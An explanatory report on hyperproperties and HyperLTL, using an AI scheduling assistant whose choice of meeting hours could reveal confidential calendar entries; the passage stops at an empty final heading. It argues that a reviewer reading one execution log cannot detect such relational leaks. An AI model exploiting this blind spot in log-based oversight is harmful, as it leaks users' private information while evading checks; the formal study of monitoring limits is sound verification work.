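# Hyperproperties and why some task intentions cannot be checked on a single execution trace

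## Executions, traces and requirements on a single run

A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a system's possible executions, so whether one execution is acceptable can depend on the others. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) sets out the theory for computer security, where the best-known example is the requirement that secret data have no effect on what an outsider sees. Most requirements that programmers write down are simpler. A single run of a program meets or breaks "never divide by zero" by itself, and anyone with a complete record of the run can check it. The difference matters to people who give a program a task with limits on how it may do it and then read the log to check that it kept to them, because one log cannot show a breach of some limits.

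### States, traces and systems

A state is a snapshot of a system, the value of each of its variables at one moment. An execution is one run of the system from start to finish, or without end if the system, like an operating system, has no natural stopping point. A trace is the recorded sequence of states of one execution. Lamport, in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2026), illustrates this with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The program keeps two variables, x and y, and subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. From 12 and 16 it produces the trace

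(12, 16) → (12, 4) → (8, 4) → (4, 4)

and stops with the answer, 4.

What goes into a state depends on what one wants to check, since nobody can check a requirement about something the trace leaves out. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), says that a sequence of actions, or of states paired with actions, would suit his purposes equally well. For a program that handles someone's mail and calendar, the trace would naturally consist of the calls it makes and the messages it sends.

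Clarkson and Schneider treat every trace as infinite. When a run stops, they repeat its last state forever, so the trace of Euclid's algorithm continues (4, 4), (4, 4) and so on. This lets a single definition cover both programs that halt and programs that do not.

Nearly every system has more than one trace. Euclid's program has one for each pair of starting numbers. Even a fixed input can lead to different runs. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) describes a system by its states, its initial state and a relation that links each state to its possible successors. Executions branch wherever a state has several successors. In a program made of several processes, the branching comes from the order in which the processes take their steps. Formally, a system is a non-empty set of infinite traces. The set contains every trace the program could produce, whether or not anyone ever observes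 it.

### Trace properties

A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or breaks by itself. Formally it is a set of traces, namely those that meet the requirement. A system T satisfies a trace property P when all the traces of T lie in P:

T ⊨ P exactly when T ⊆ P.

Clarkson and Schneider's example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file, which one might impose on a downloaded program to stop it from sending private files away. With t[i] for the state at position i of trace t, the rule is the set

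NRW is the set of traces in which no network write occurs after a file read.

A trace with a file read at step 3 and a network write at step 7 is outside this set, whatever the program's other traces contain. Schneider calls a set of traces a property only if each trace's membership depends on that trace alone. A property can involve counting or averaging, as long as each calculation uses a single trace. For example, "In each execution, the mean response time is under one second" is a trace property.

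### Safety and liveness

Trace properties differ in how a breach comes to light. A safety property rules out some bad event, and the network rule is one. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put the idea in a form equivalent to this:

P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.

The definition requires that the bad event show up after finitely many steps and that nothing later can repair it. In the trace above, the prefix ending at step 7 is enough to establish a violation, because nothing later can unsend the data. Schneider draws the corresponding monitor as a machine with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", so it needs only one bit of memory. The first read moves it to the second state, which has no transition for a send.

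A liveness property requires some good event, and the condition is that the good event always remains possible:

P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation in P.

"Every request is answered" is the standard example of a liveness property. However many requests are waiting, the system could still answer all of them, so an observer can never conclude that the requirement has failed. A liveness property can also require an event to keep recurring. Freedom from starvation, for example, requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so an observer can't confirm it after any finite number of steps.

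Adding a deadline can turn a requirement into a safety property. Schneider notes that "nobody waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, while "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum time" is, because the violation occurs at a specific moment, when the wait passes the limit. People who write requirements therefore have some control over whether an observer can detect a violation during a run, since they can replace "eventually" with a limit such as "within ten seconds".

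Many requirements mix the two. Euclid's program should stop, and the answer should be right if it does; the demand that it stop is liveness, and the demand about the answer is safety. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property splits in this way, as the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but a direct argument is short:

1. Given P, let C be the set of traces whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P. C is a safety property, and it contains P.
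2. Let L be the set of all traces except those that lie in C but outside P. A trace in both C and L must then lie in P, and every trace in P lies in both.
3. L is a liveness property. If a finite trace has a continuation in P, that continuation lies in L. If it has none, then none of its continuations lies in C, so all of them lie in L.

### Writing requirements in temporal logic

Formulas of this kind soon become tedious to write with explicit positions i and j. Pnueli proposed using temporal logic instead, and argued that the usual notions of program correctness reduce to invariance, where something holds throughout the run, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow. The version now in general use is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and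 four temporal operators.

| Operator | Example | The example holds at a step of the trace when |
|---|---|---|
| always, G | G ¬error | no error occurs at this step or any later one |
| eventually, F | F done | "done" is true at this step or some later one |
| next, X | X answer | "answer" is true at the step right after this one |
| until, U | waiting U served | "served" is true now or later, and "waiting" is true at every step before that |

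*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) takes only "next" and "until" as basic temporal operators and derives the others from them. F φ abbreviates "true until φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never does. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step.

The network rule now takes one line:

G (read → X G ¬write)

At every step, if the system reads a file, then from the next step onwards it never writes to the network. "Every request is answered" becomes

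G (request → F answer),

although something slips in the translation. Two requests followed by a single answer satisfy the formula, whereas Clarkson and Schneider's definition asks for a response to each request. A requirement in plain English often has several formal readings, and someone has to choose.

A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do. The quantifier "all" is part of the definition of satisfaction, not the formula. The definition applies the formula to one trace at a time, so an LTL formula always expresses a trace property.

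### The scheduling assistant

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that act through tools such as calendars and mail in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. The rest of this report uses one of their simple examples. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may share which times are free and which are busy, but not the reasons. The user allows its offers to depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why another slot is busy.

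Two example runs have the same request and the same free hours, which include 10 and 11 o'clock.

- **Run A:** an ordinary meeting takes up the 9 o'clock slot. The assistant reads the calendar and offers 10.
- **Run B:** a confidential interview takes up the 9 o'clock slot. The assistant reads the calendar and offers 11.

The obvious rules for such an assistant are trace properties. It should offer only free slots, G (offer → free). It should never mention a reason, G ¬reason. It should make an offer at some point, F offer. Runs A and B satisfy all three. Each run's log, read on its own, shows an assistant that looked at a calendar and proposed a free hour.

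Comparing the logs shows how the assistant's choice of times can reveal confidential information. If the assistant regularly behaves this way, a colleague who has noticed the habit can infer from an offer of 11 that something confidential is happening at 9, even though no message mentioned it.

### Refuting and confirming

Suppose the assistant once offers a busy hour. This one trace shows that the system does not satisfy G (offer → free), because it is one of the system's traces and is not in the property. The log up to and including that offer is enough to show this, whatever the assistant offers afterwards.

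Run A shows that the assistant complied in that run, but not that it would comply with any other calendar. If a working week has forty one-hour slots, and each is free, holds an ordinary meeting or holds a confidential one, there are 3⁴⁰ possible calendars, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, and the assistant might fail on just one of them. So one trace can refute the claim that a system satisfies a safety property but cannot confirm it, unless nothing could violate the property or the system is already known to have only one trace.

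Lamport concedes that it may seem unreasonable to require a program to behave correctly in every possible execution. He would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the times he ran it, and he thinks extensive testing can ensure this for many programs. Testing usually cannot ensure it for programs with several processes, because tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings of their steps, and a program that has run correctly for years can start to fail often after a small change to the hardware or operating system.

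Logs alone cannot confirm that a program satisfies a requirement on every run. For Euclid's program, a short proof can. x and y begin as the two starting numbers, and each subtraction leaves their greatest common divisor unchanged, so when x and y become equal, both are the answer. This proof covers infinitely many traces without running the program. A model checker, a tool that mechanically goes through all the executions of a program, can also confirm a property, though in practice only for small instances. Both methods need a description of the program, so a person who has only the log of a run can use neither.

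Liveness also complicates refutation. An infinite trace in which some request is never answered refutes "every request is answered", but no one can record an infinite trace, and every finite part of it is compatible with a later answer. In principle, one trace is still enough to refute a trace property. If a system violates the property P, its set of traces T is not contained in P, so at least one trace in T lies outside P, and that trace alone is a counterexample.

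The user of the scheduling assistant also intended that the hour it offers should not depend on why another hour is busy. Runs A and B each offer a free hour and give no reason. If the assistant has broken this rule, could any single trace prove it?

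## What a hyperproperty is and why one trace may not reveal a violation

No single trace could prove that the assistant broke the rule if the person checking knows nothing else about the assistant and never accuses one that keeps the rule. Proving this takes four steps, after first defining what a requirement on a whole system is.

### Sets of acceptable systems

A trace property is a set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider, who coined the word "hyperproperty" in 2008, go up one level and define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. Since a system is a set of traces, a hyperproperty is in effect a list of acceptable systems, and a system T satisfies a hyperproperty H when T is on the list:

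T ⊨ H exactly when T ∈ H.

A system with trace set T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, which we can check one trace at a time. It satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H, which we cannot check this way because H may contain T but exclude a system with one more or one fewer trace. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) still uses this definition unchanged.

The concept of a hyperproperty is very broad. Any yes-or-no fact about a system that its traces determine corresponds to a hyperproperty, namely the set of all systems for which the fact is true. Many hyperproperties have nothing to do with secrets. Finkbeiner gives an example from coding theory, where an encoder turns messages into strings of bits and sends them over a noisy line. The strings for different messages should differ in at least d places, so that the receiver can still tell them apart after a few errors. If d = 3,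 the strings 00000 and 00001 are each acceptable alone, but an encoder may not use them for two different messages because they differ in only one place.

The scheduling rule has the same shape. Write in(t) for the permitted inputs of a trace t, here the request and the free hours, and out(t) for the hour that the assistant offers. The rule is then the hyperproperty

R is the set of all systems T such that, for any traces t and t′ in T, if in(t) = in(t′) then out(t) = out(t′).

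Runs A and B have the same permitted inputs, and the assistant offers 10 in one and 11 in the other, so every system that contains both runs is outside R. R also excludes an assistant that chooses among the free hours by tossing a coin, although the coin toss reveals nothing about the interview. Random behaviour needs a statistical version of the rule.

### Telling a trace property from a relational requirement

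Each trace property P has a counterpart among the hyperproperties. The systems that satisfy P are those with T ⊆ P, so the hyperproperty that accepts exactly the same systems is the set of all subsets of P, its powerset. Clarkson and Schneider call this the lift of P and write it [P]. If P contains only two traces, a and b, then

[P] = { ∅, {a}, {b}, {a, b} }.

For mathematical convenience, the rest of this section assumes that every hyperproperty contains the empty set ∅. Including ∅ doesn't change which systems satisfy a hyperproperty, because every system has at least one trace.

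A powerset is closed under subsets, meaning that an acceptable system stays acceptable after losing some of its traces. It is also closed under unions, meaning that merging acceptable systems gives another acceptable system. Together these conditions pick out the trace properties:

A hyperproperty H is the lift of a trace property exactly when H is closed under subsets and under unions.

1. Suppose H = [P]. A subset of a subset of P is again a subset of P, and so is a union of subsets of P. Both conditions hold.
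2. Suppose instead that both conditions hold, and let P be the union of all the sets in H. Closure under unions puts P itself in H.
3. Closure under subsets then puts every subset of P in H. Every set in H is a subset of P, because P is the union of them all. So H = [P].

Lück (2020), in *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics*, states the same equivalence for logics whose formulas describe sets of traces. He calls a formula "flat" if a set T satisfies it exactly when each trace in T, taken as a one-trace set, satisfies it. A hyperproperty that does not meet this condition is a relational requirement, since no trace property accepts the same systems.

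R fails because it is not closed under unions. The sets {A} and {B} are both in R, but their union {A, B} is not. R is closed under subsets, because removing traces cannot create a pair that disagrees. Other requirements fail in other ways.

| Requirement | Closed under subsets | Closed under unions |
|---|---|---|
| No run mentions a reason | yes | yes |
| Same permitted inputs, same offer | yes | no |
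| At least one run offers a Friday hour | no | yes |
| The mean response time over all runs is at most one second | no | no |

Only the rule about reasons is a trace property. A single trace that contains a Friday offer confirms the Friday requirement, but no finite number of traces can refute it.

The unions in the test may involve infinitely many systems. Lück's example of why this matters is bounded termination, which requires that there be some number c such that every run of the system stops within c steps. A program that reads a number n and stops after n steps violates this requirement. Each run stops, and any finite set of runs is bounded by the length of its longest run, but no single bound covers all the runs. An observer with a million of the program's logs would therefore still have no proof of the violation.

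### The single-trace argument

Suppose a reviewer receives one log and must either flag it or let it pass. The argument has three premises.

- **No false alarms.** The reviewer never flags a trace that some system satisfying R could have produced.
- **One trace.** The verdict depends on this log alone, so the reviewer does not compare it with earlier ones.
- **No knowledge of the rest of the system.** For all the reviewer knows, the system's other traces could be anything, and there might not be any.

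Under these premises the reviewer can never flag anything:

1. Take any trace t, and consider the system {t}, which has no other trace.
2. To violate R, this system would need two traces with the same permitted inputs and different outputs. The only pair available is t with itself, and out(t) = out(t).
3. So {t} satisfies R, which means that a system satisfying R could have produced t.
4. By the first premise, the reviewer does not flag t. Since t could have been any trace, the reviewer flags none.

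This holds however skilled the reviewer is. A more detailed log helps only if it includes information about other runs, such as a copy of the assistant's code, and then the third premise no longer holds.

Even a reviewer who knows that the assistant accepts every calendar cannot flag run A or run B on its own. This knowledge rules out {t}, which handles only one calendar, and Clarkson and Schneider show that some of their results need extra assumptions when the class of possible systems contains no one-trace systems. But the argument here does not depend on {t}. Suppose an assistant offers 11 whenever the request and the free hours are the same as in run B, and the earliest free hour otherwise. It handles every calendar, its offers depend only on permitted inputs, and run B is one of its traces. Replacing 11 with 10 gives an assistant that also meets these conditions and has run A as one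 of its traces.

A single run can reveal a violation if the reviewer knows enough about the program. Suppose 10 is the earliest free hour, and the reviewer knows the assistant is one of two programs. One always offers the earliest free hour. The other does the same, except that it leaves an hour's gap after anything confidential. Run B is then enough to prove a violation, since only the second program offers 11. Schneider points out that compilers and theorem provers have this kind of advantage because they work from the program's text.

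Giving up the second premise is enough too, because anyone who holds the logs of both A and B can see the breach.

The remaining option is to tolerate false alarms. A reviewer could enforce a stricter rule that is a trace property, such as "always offer the earliest free hour". Any assistant that obeys this rule also satisfies R, because the free hours alone determine which one is earliest, and run B violates it immediately. However, the reviewer would also flag a discreet assistant that always offers the latest free hour. According to Schneider, mechanisms that watch single executions and are said to prevent information flow all work this way: they enforce a policy that implies the absence of a flow but is not equivalent to it. The ban on network writes after file reads is one such policy, and it blocks many harmless messages. This tradeoff is often reasonable, especially if the person who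 sets the task does not mind which of several discreet behaviours the assistant adopts.

*Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) describes a general class of requirements that includes R. Each requirement is built from a relation between two traces, and a system complies when every pair of its traces, including each trace paired with itself, stands in that relation. "If the inputs agree, the outputs agree" always holds between a trace and itself, so every one-trace system complies. If the relation also includes the clause "and neither trace mentions a reason", a trace that mentions one does not stand in the relation to itself, and its log alone is enough to prove a breach. The combined requirement is still relational because it excludes {A, B}.

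Without other knowledge of the system, a single trace t shows a violation of a hyperproperty H exactly when no system in H contains t. If H is closed under subsets, it is enough to check whether {t} is in H, because {t} is a subset of any system that contains t. So if a one-trace system violates such a hyperproperty, observing its trace in any system is enough to show a violation.

### Hypersafety and k-safety

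Several traces together can reveal a violation that no single trace reveals, so Clarkson and Schneider generalize safety to sets of traces. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce its states one by one and can reset it at any moment to begin a new run. After a finite time, the observer has an observation M, which is a finite set of finite traces. They write M ≤ T if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in the set T. T may also contain traces that the observer has not seen at all, because watching a system for a finite time can never rule out further behavior.

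A hyperproperty is called hypersafety if every system that violates it can produce an observation that no system satisfying it can produce.

As with ordinary safety, the bad event must occur in finite time and be irreparable. R meets both conditions because the logs of runs A and B, up to and including the two offers, form such an M, and nothing the assistant does later, in these runs or in new ones, can make the two offers equal.

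Many systems take inputs and produce outputs throughout a run. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) treats a version of the rule for such systems, in which two runs must produce the same outputs for as long as their inputs have been the same. In the paper's example, two traces receive the same input at each of the first three steps. Both produce an output at steps one and two, but only one does at step three. These three steps of the two traces are enough to establish a violation, whatever follows.

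A hyperproperty is k-safety if it is hypersafety and the observation M in the definition never needs more than k traces. R is 2-safety, and the 1-safety hyperproperties are exactly the lifts of the ordinary safety properties.

The k in k-safety is an upper bound on the number of traces needed to show a violation. One trace can show a violation of "Never mention a reason", so the rule is 1-safety, and therefore also 2-safety and 3-safety. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their representations of k-safety requirements. They show that one can turn a description of violations as groups of k traces into a description that uses groups of any larger size, by listing a trace more than once. So a single trace may still reveal a violation of a 2-safety rule.

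"2-safety but not 1-safety" is a stronger description, which *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) applies to noninterference, the requirement that a protected input have no effect on what a given observer sees. It means that at least one breach takes two traces to show, though others may take only one. For example, the combined rule above, with its clause about reasons, is 2-safety and not 1-safety, yet a single log that contains a reason violates it. Claiming that no single trace ever reveals a breach therefore requires checking the systems that have only one trace.

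Some requirements need many more than two traces. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* also covers limits on how much of a secret a program may leak. For a limit of q bits, with leakage measured by min-entropy, which reflects an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, the requirement is k-safety with

k = ⌊2^q⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula is easiest to understand for a deterministic program whose possible secrets are all equally likely. If such a program has n possible outputs, it leaks log₂ n bits by this measure, so an observer who wants to prove a leak of more than q bits must see more than 2^q different outputs. For a limit of one bit that takes three traces, and for ten bits it takes 1,025. If one measures leakage by Shannon entropy instead, the usual measure of average information, no fixed k is enough.

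### A secret in k shares

Clarkson and Schneider illustrate k-safety with a system that protects a secret by splitting it into k shares, all of which one needs to reconstruct it. The system can output a share as an action. Their requirement, SecSₖ, is that the system's executions, taken together, never output all k shares.

If k = 3 and three runs each output a different share, an observer needs all three logs to prove a breach, because two logs don't show that the remaining share is ever output. A single run that output all three shares would also be proof, which is why the definition says "at most k".

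SecS requires that, for every k, the system never output all the shares of a secret it has split into k shares. It is the intersection of the requirements for each fixed k. (Clarkson and Schneider's formula has a union here, but the sentence it is meant to express calls for an intersection.) SecS is hypersafety because a system that violates it outputs all the shares of some secret, and since those shares are finite in number, finitely many logs are enough to prove the violation.

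But no fixed number of logs is enough to prove every violation. For any n, a system can split a secret into n + 1 shares and have n + 1 runs, each of which outputs a different share. This system violates SecS, but any n of its runs leave out at least one share. A system with only those n runs would comply, so n logs cannot prove the violation. Clarkson and Schneider can reduce any k-safety requirement to an ordinary safety property by running k copies of the system side by side, but no number of copies works for SecS.

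### Hyperliveness and the mean response time

Liveness generalizes in the same way.

A hyperproperty H is hyperliveness if, for every observation M, there is a system T in H with M ≤ T.

However bad the logs look so far, some compliant system could have produced them. Clarkson and Schneider's example comes from service contracts, which may promise that the mean response time over all executions will be at most one second. Suppose an observer has recorded ten responses that took five seconds each. If the system's other runs contain ninety responses of 0.1 seconds, the mean over all hundred is 0.59 seconds and the provider has kept the promise. The observer can go on collecting slow responses for as long as he likes, and enough fast ones elsewhere would still make up for them. (For a system with infinitely many responses, one first has to decide what "mean" should mean, which Clarkson and Schneider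 leave open.)

A slow trace does not refute this promise, but the reason differs from the scheduling assistant example, where each run was acceptable alone and the violation came from how the runs compared. A system with only the slow trace would violate this promise, but a system that also has other traces may satisfy it.

A provider that wants to make a checkable promise can instead set a deadline for each response. This changes what the customer is promised, because a service with a good average response time may now fail because of one slow afternoon.

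### Removing behaviours

Programmers often start from a loose specification that allows many behaviours and narrow it step by step. Each narrower version is a refinement of the one before, meaning its traces are a subset of that version's traces. Refinement always preserves trace properties. For example, if no run of the loose version divides by zero, no run of a narrower version does.

Refining a system can break a relational requirement. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and nothing determines which of the three it picks. The set of possible outputs must be the same whatever the secret is. One refinement of this system always outputs h, which violates the requirement.

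| System | Possible outputs if h = 0 | Possible outputs if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0, 1 or h | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Always outputs h | 0 | 1 |

The first system satisfies the requirement. The second announces the secret, though it does nothing that the first could not also have done. What made an output of 1 uninformative was that the system might have produced it with h = 0 as well, and the refinement removes that possibility. (The requirement concerns only which outputs are possible. If the first system picks each of its three options with equal probability, it outputs 1 two times in three when h is 1 and one time in three when h is 0, so it leaks something too.)

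The same thing could happen to the scheduling assistant. Suppose its user adopts a looser rule than R, under which the assistant may choose among the free hours as long as the set of hours it might offer does not depend on why other hours are busy. When 9 o'clock is taken, for whatever reason, it might offer 10 or 11. Then somebody adds a filter that blocks offers of the hour right after a confidential interview, perhaps to give people time to recover. The filter only prevents offers, but now when the assistant offers 10, a colleague who knows about the filter can conclude that the 9 o'clock entry is not a confidential interview.

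Refinement preserves exactly the hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, which include all hypersafety properties. If a smaller system T′ violates a hypersafety requirement, some observation M ≤ T′ proves it. Every trace of T′ is also a trace of the larger system T, so M ≤ T, and T already violated the requirement. Since R is a hypersafety property, a filter that only removes runs cannot make a system that satisfies R violate it.

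It is possible to make any hyperproperty closed under subsets by also accepting every smaller version of each acceptable system. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) does this for a small hyperproperty over three traces, which becomes

{ ∅, {t₁}, {t₂}, {t₃}, {t₂, t₃} }.

This hyperproperty is still relational, since it accepts {t₁} and {t₂} but not {t₁, t₂}. The repair would be useless for the secret bit, though, because the smaller versions it would allow include the system that always outputs h.

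### The intersection theorem

Clarkson and Schneider extend Alpern and Schneider's result about trace properties by proving that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety and a hyperliveness hyperproperty. One of their examples is a medical information system that must keep patients' records confidential and must eventually notify patients when someone has accessed them. If confidentiality means that what an outsider sees never varies with the records, it is hypersafety. Eventual notification is a liveness property, so lifting it to a hyperproperty gives hyperliveness.

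The proof is the same as for trace properties, except that it uses observations instead of finite prefixes. The hypersafety part S of H contains every system T for which each observation M ≤ T also fits some system in H. The hyperliveness part L contains every system in H and every system outside S.

The construction also shows that an observation rules out H exactly when it rules out S. If the observation fits no system in H, then by the definition of S it fits none in S. The converse holds because S contains H. For the scheduling rule, S is R itself, and two logs can be enough to refute the rule. For the promise about mean response time, S contains every system, so finite logs alone can never refute it.

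## HyperLTL, a logic that quantifies over traces

Sets of sets are enough to define which systems comply, but checking the scheduling rule by computer requires a formula. HyperLTL, which adds names for traces to LTL, is a logic for writing such formulas. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) proposed it, and *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gave it the form that most later work uses.

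### Why LTL cannot relate traces

An LTL formula always expresses a trace property, and the scheduling rule is not one, so no LTL formula can express it.

To compare two traces, a formula must be able to refer to both at the same time, and not all quantifiers make this possible. CTL*, an older logic for systems whose executions branch, has a quantifier A that means "on all paths from here". Clarkson and colleagues use its definition to show that AAφ cannot compare two paths. The outer A picks a path p, the inner A picks a path p′, and φ then applies to p′ alone, with no way to refer back to p. QPTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over propositions, is also limited to individual traces, as *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* points out.

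### Syntax and semantics

A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over traces: ∀π means "for all traces π" and ∃π means "there is a trace π". After the quantifiers comes an LTL formula in which every atomic proposition carries the name of a trace. For example, reason_π means that the proposition "reason" is true on the trace π. To evaluate a formula on a system T, one assigns traces to the variables from left to right:

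- ∀π φ holds if φ holds whichever trace of T one assigns to π.
- ∃π φ holds if φ holds for at least one trace of T that one could assign to π.
- a_π holds at step i if a is true at step i of the trace assigned to π.
- "Not", "and", "next" and "until" work as in LTL, except that time moves forward on all the assigned traces together.

The quantifiers range only over the system's traces, so "there is a trace" means that the system can produce such a trace. Two variables can stand for the same trace.

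Koleini and colleagues note that putting a single universal quantifier in front of any LTL formula turns it into a HyperLTL formula. The rule against mentioning reasons becomes ∀π G ¬reason_π. "At least one run offers a Friday hour", which no LTL formula expresses, becomes ∃π F friday_π.

Refinement preserves any formula whose quantifiers are all universal, because removing traces only leaves fewer assignments to check.

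### The scheduling rule as a formula

The rule needs one more temporal operator, "release", written R. The formula φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the first step at which φ holds, and forever if φ never does. In terms of "until", it is ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). Finkbeiner uses it to express that some outputs depend only on certain inputs. For the scheduling assistant, his formula becomes

∀π ∀π′. (permitted inputs differ) R (offers agree).

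"Permitted inputs differ" means that, at the current step, at least one permitted input, such as free10, is true on one trace and false on the other. "Offers agree" abbreviates (offer10_π ↔ offer10_π′) ∧ (offer11_π ↔ offer11_π′) and so on for the other hours, where ↔ means "if and only if".

The offers must still agree at the step where the inputs first differ, because the assistant needs a step to react. In Finkbeiner's model of a system with inputs and outputs, each output depends only on inputs from earlier steps.

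Here are runs A and B as traces, along with a run C in which 10 o'clock is also taken. Each entry lists the true propositions, and the final state repeats forever.

| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 and every later step |
|---|---|---|
| A | request, free10, free11 | free10, free11, offer10 |
| B | request, free10, free11, confidential9 | free10, free11, confidential9, offer11 |
| C | request, free11 | free11, offer11 |

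In **the system {A}**, the only possible assignment gives the trace A to both variables. The offers therefore agree at every step, and the formula holds.

**The system {B}.** It holds here for the same reason.

For the system {A, B}, there are four ways to assign traces to π and π′. The two that use the same trace twice satisfy the formula. When π is A and π′ is B, the permitted inputs agree at step 0, because confidential9 is not one of them, and neither trace contains an offer at that step. At step 1 the permitted inputs still agree, but offer10 is true on A and false on B. The formula allows the offers to differ only once the permitted inputs have differed, so it is false for this assignment and therefore for the system.

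**The system {A, C}** satisfies the formula. The permitted inputs differ at step 0, because 10 o'clock is free only in A. Neither trace contains an offer at that step, so the offers agree there, as the formula requires, and they may differ from step 1 on.

This formula is slightly stricter than the rule R of the previous section if permitted inputs can arrive during a run. Suppose a colleague's replies count as permitted inputs, and two runs have the same permitted inputs until the assistant has made its first offer, which the colleague then accepts in one run and declines in the other. R puts no condition on this pair because the complete sequences of permitted inputs differ, but the release formula still requires the first offers to be equal.

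### "For all, there is"

Many requirements need both kinds of quantifier. One example is the looser scheduling rule, under which the assistant may choose freely among several hours. It requires that for every run there is another with the same permitted inputs and the same offer but a different reason for the busy slot. A switch between "for all" and "there is" is called a quantifier alternation, and it makes formulas much harder to check.

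An abstract example shows what it involves. Suppose a system outputs one bit at each step, and b means that the current bit is 1. Consider

∀π ∃π′. b_π′ ↔ X b_π,

which requires that for every trace π there be a trace π′ whose first bit equals the second bit of π. If the system can produce every infinite sequence of bits, the formula holds, because some trace starts with whichever bit is needed.

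*Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) treats such formulas as a game between two players. The "for all" player builds π one state at a time, and after each move the "there is" player must add a state to π′. The formula holds if the "there is" player has a strategy that always makes the pair satisfy the rest of the formula, because that strategy produces a suitable π′ for every π.

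The converse fails for the bit formula. The "there is" player has to choose the first bit of π′ after seeing only the first bit of π. If she picks 0, her opponent makes the second bit of π a 1, and if she picks 1, he makes it a 0, so she always loses. The formula is still true because ∃π′ lets the choice of π′ depend on all of π, including the bits the player has not yet seen.

Coenen and colleagues fix this by adding prophecy variables, which give the "there is" player some information about her opponent's future moves without changing what the system does. In the example, one variable whose value is the next bit of π is enough for her to win.

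### Model checking universal formulas

For a formula with only universal quantifiers, the standard method of model checking is self-composition, which means running copies of the system side by side. For two quantifiers, a state of the combined system is a pair of ordinary states, and a trace of the combined system is a sequence of such pairs. Running A beside B gives one combined trace:

(A's step 0, B's step 0) → (A's step 1, B's step 1) → …

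The scheduling rule is now an ordinary LTL formula about the left and right halves of one trace, and an LTL model checker can check it. The combined trace records two executions, so this does not contradict the single-trace argument.

Clarkson and Schneider's reduction of k-safety to ordinary safety uses the same product and needs no formula. For a k-safety hyperproperty H, a combined trace of k components is called bad if there is an observation M of at most k finite traces such that no system in H can produce all the traces in M, and each trace in M is the beginning of some component.

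1. Suppose a system T violates H. Then some such M satisfies M ≤ T. For each trace in M, pick a trace of T that begins with it, and repeat one of them if there are fewer than k. Side by side, they form a bad combined trace.
2. Suppose instead that k copies of T can produce a bad combined trace. Its components are traces of T, so M ≤ T for some M that no system in H can produce. Hence T violates H.
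3. A bad combined trace reveals itself after finitely many steps, as soon as the longest trace in M is complete, and nothing later can undo it. So "no combined trace is bad" is a safety property, and T satisfies H exactly when the k-fold product has this property.

The two methods overlap, but each covers cases the other does not. Self-composition also works for universal formulas that are not safety properties, such as the requirement that any two runs eventually make the same offer. Clarkson and Schneider's reduction also covers k-safety requirements that nobody has written in HyperLTL.

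Either way, the product grows quickly with the number of trace variables. For two variables, a model with a thousand states gives a million pairs of states. Checking the ten-bit leakage limit from the previous section takes 1,025 trace variables, and therefore 1,025 copies of the program.

### Model checking with alternation

Self-composition alone cannot handle ∀π ∃π′ ψ, because a combined trace shows only one candidate for π′. The complete method uses Büchi automata, finite machines that read infinite sequences and accept one if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. Pacheco (2026), in *OmegaHyper*, lays out the steps:

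1. Translate ψ into an automaton that reads pairs of traces and accepts the pairs that satisfy ψ.
2. Combine it with the system, so that the second trace of each pair must be one the system can produce, and then delete the second trace from what the automaton reads. This deletion is called projection. The resulting automaton accepts a trace π exactly when the system has a suitable partner for it.
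3. Complement the automaton, which means building one that accepts exactly the traces the first one rejects. It accepts the traces with no partner.
4. Combine the complement with the system again. If some trace of the system is left, it is a counterexample, and if none is left, the formula holds.

The bit formula is false if the system's traces are instead all the bit sequences that start with 0. Only traces whose second bit is 0 then have a partner. The complement accepts traces whose second bit is 1, and the system can produce such a trace, for example 0, 1, 0, 0, …

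Step 3 takes the most computation, because a complement can be exponentially larger than the original automaton. Every further alternation requires another complement. Instead of building the last complement in full, a tool can check whether the automaton from step 2 accepts all the system's traces. Programs that do this check often build only part of the complement.

Pacheco's running example is a small program that compares a secret PIN with a number that counts down. The requirement is that for every run in which the scheduler keeps giving each thread a turn, some run with a different PIN ends with the same public result. In the three-bit version, the last bit of the result is 0 when the PIN is 001 and 1 for every other PIN. No run with a different PIN can therefore match the result of a run with PIN 001, and the tool prints a run with that PIN as a counterexample. If the number starts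 below the PIN, the two are never equal and the requirement holds.

### What checking costs

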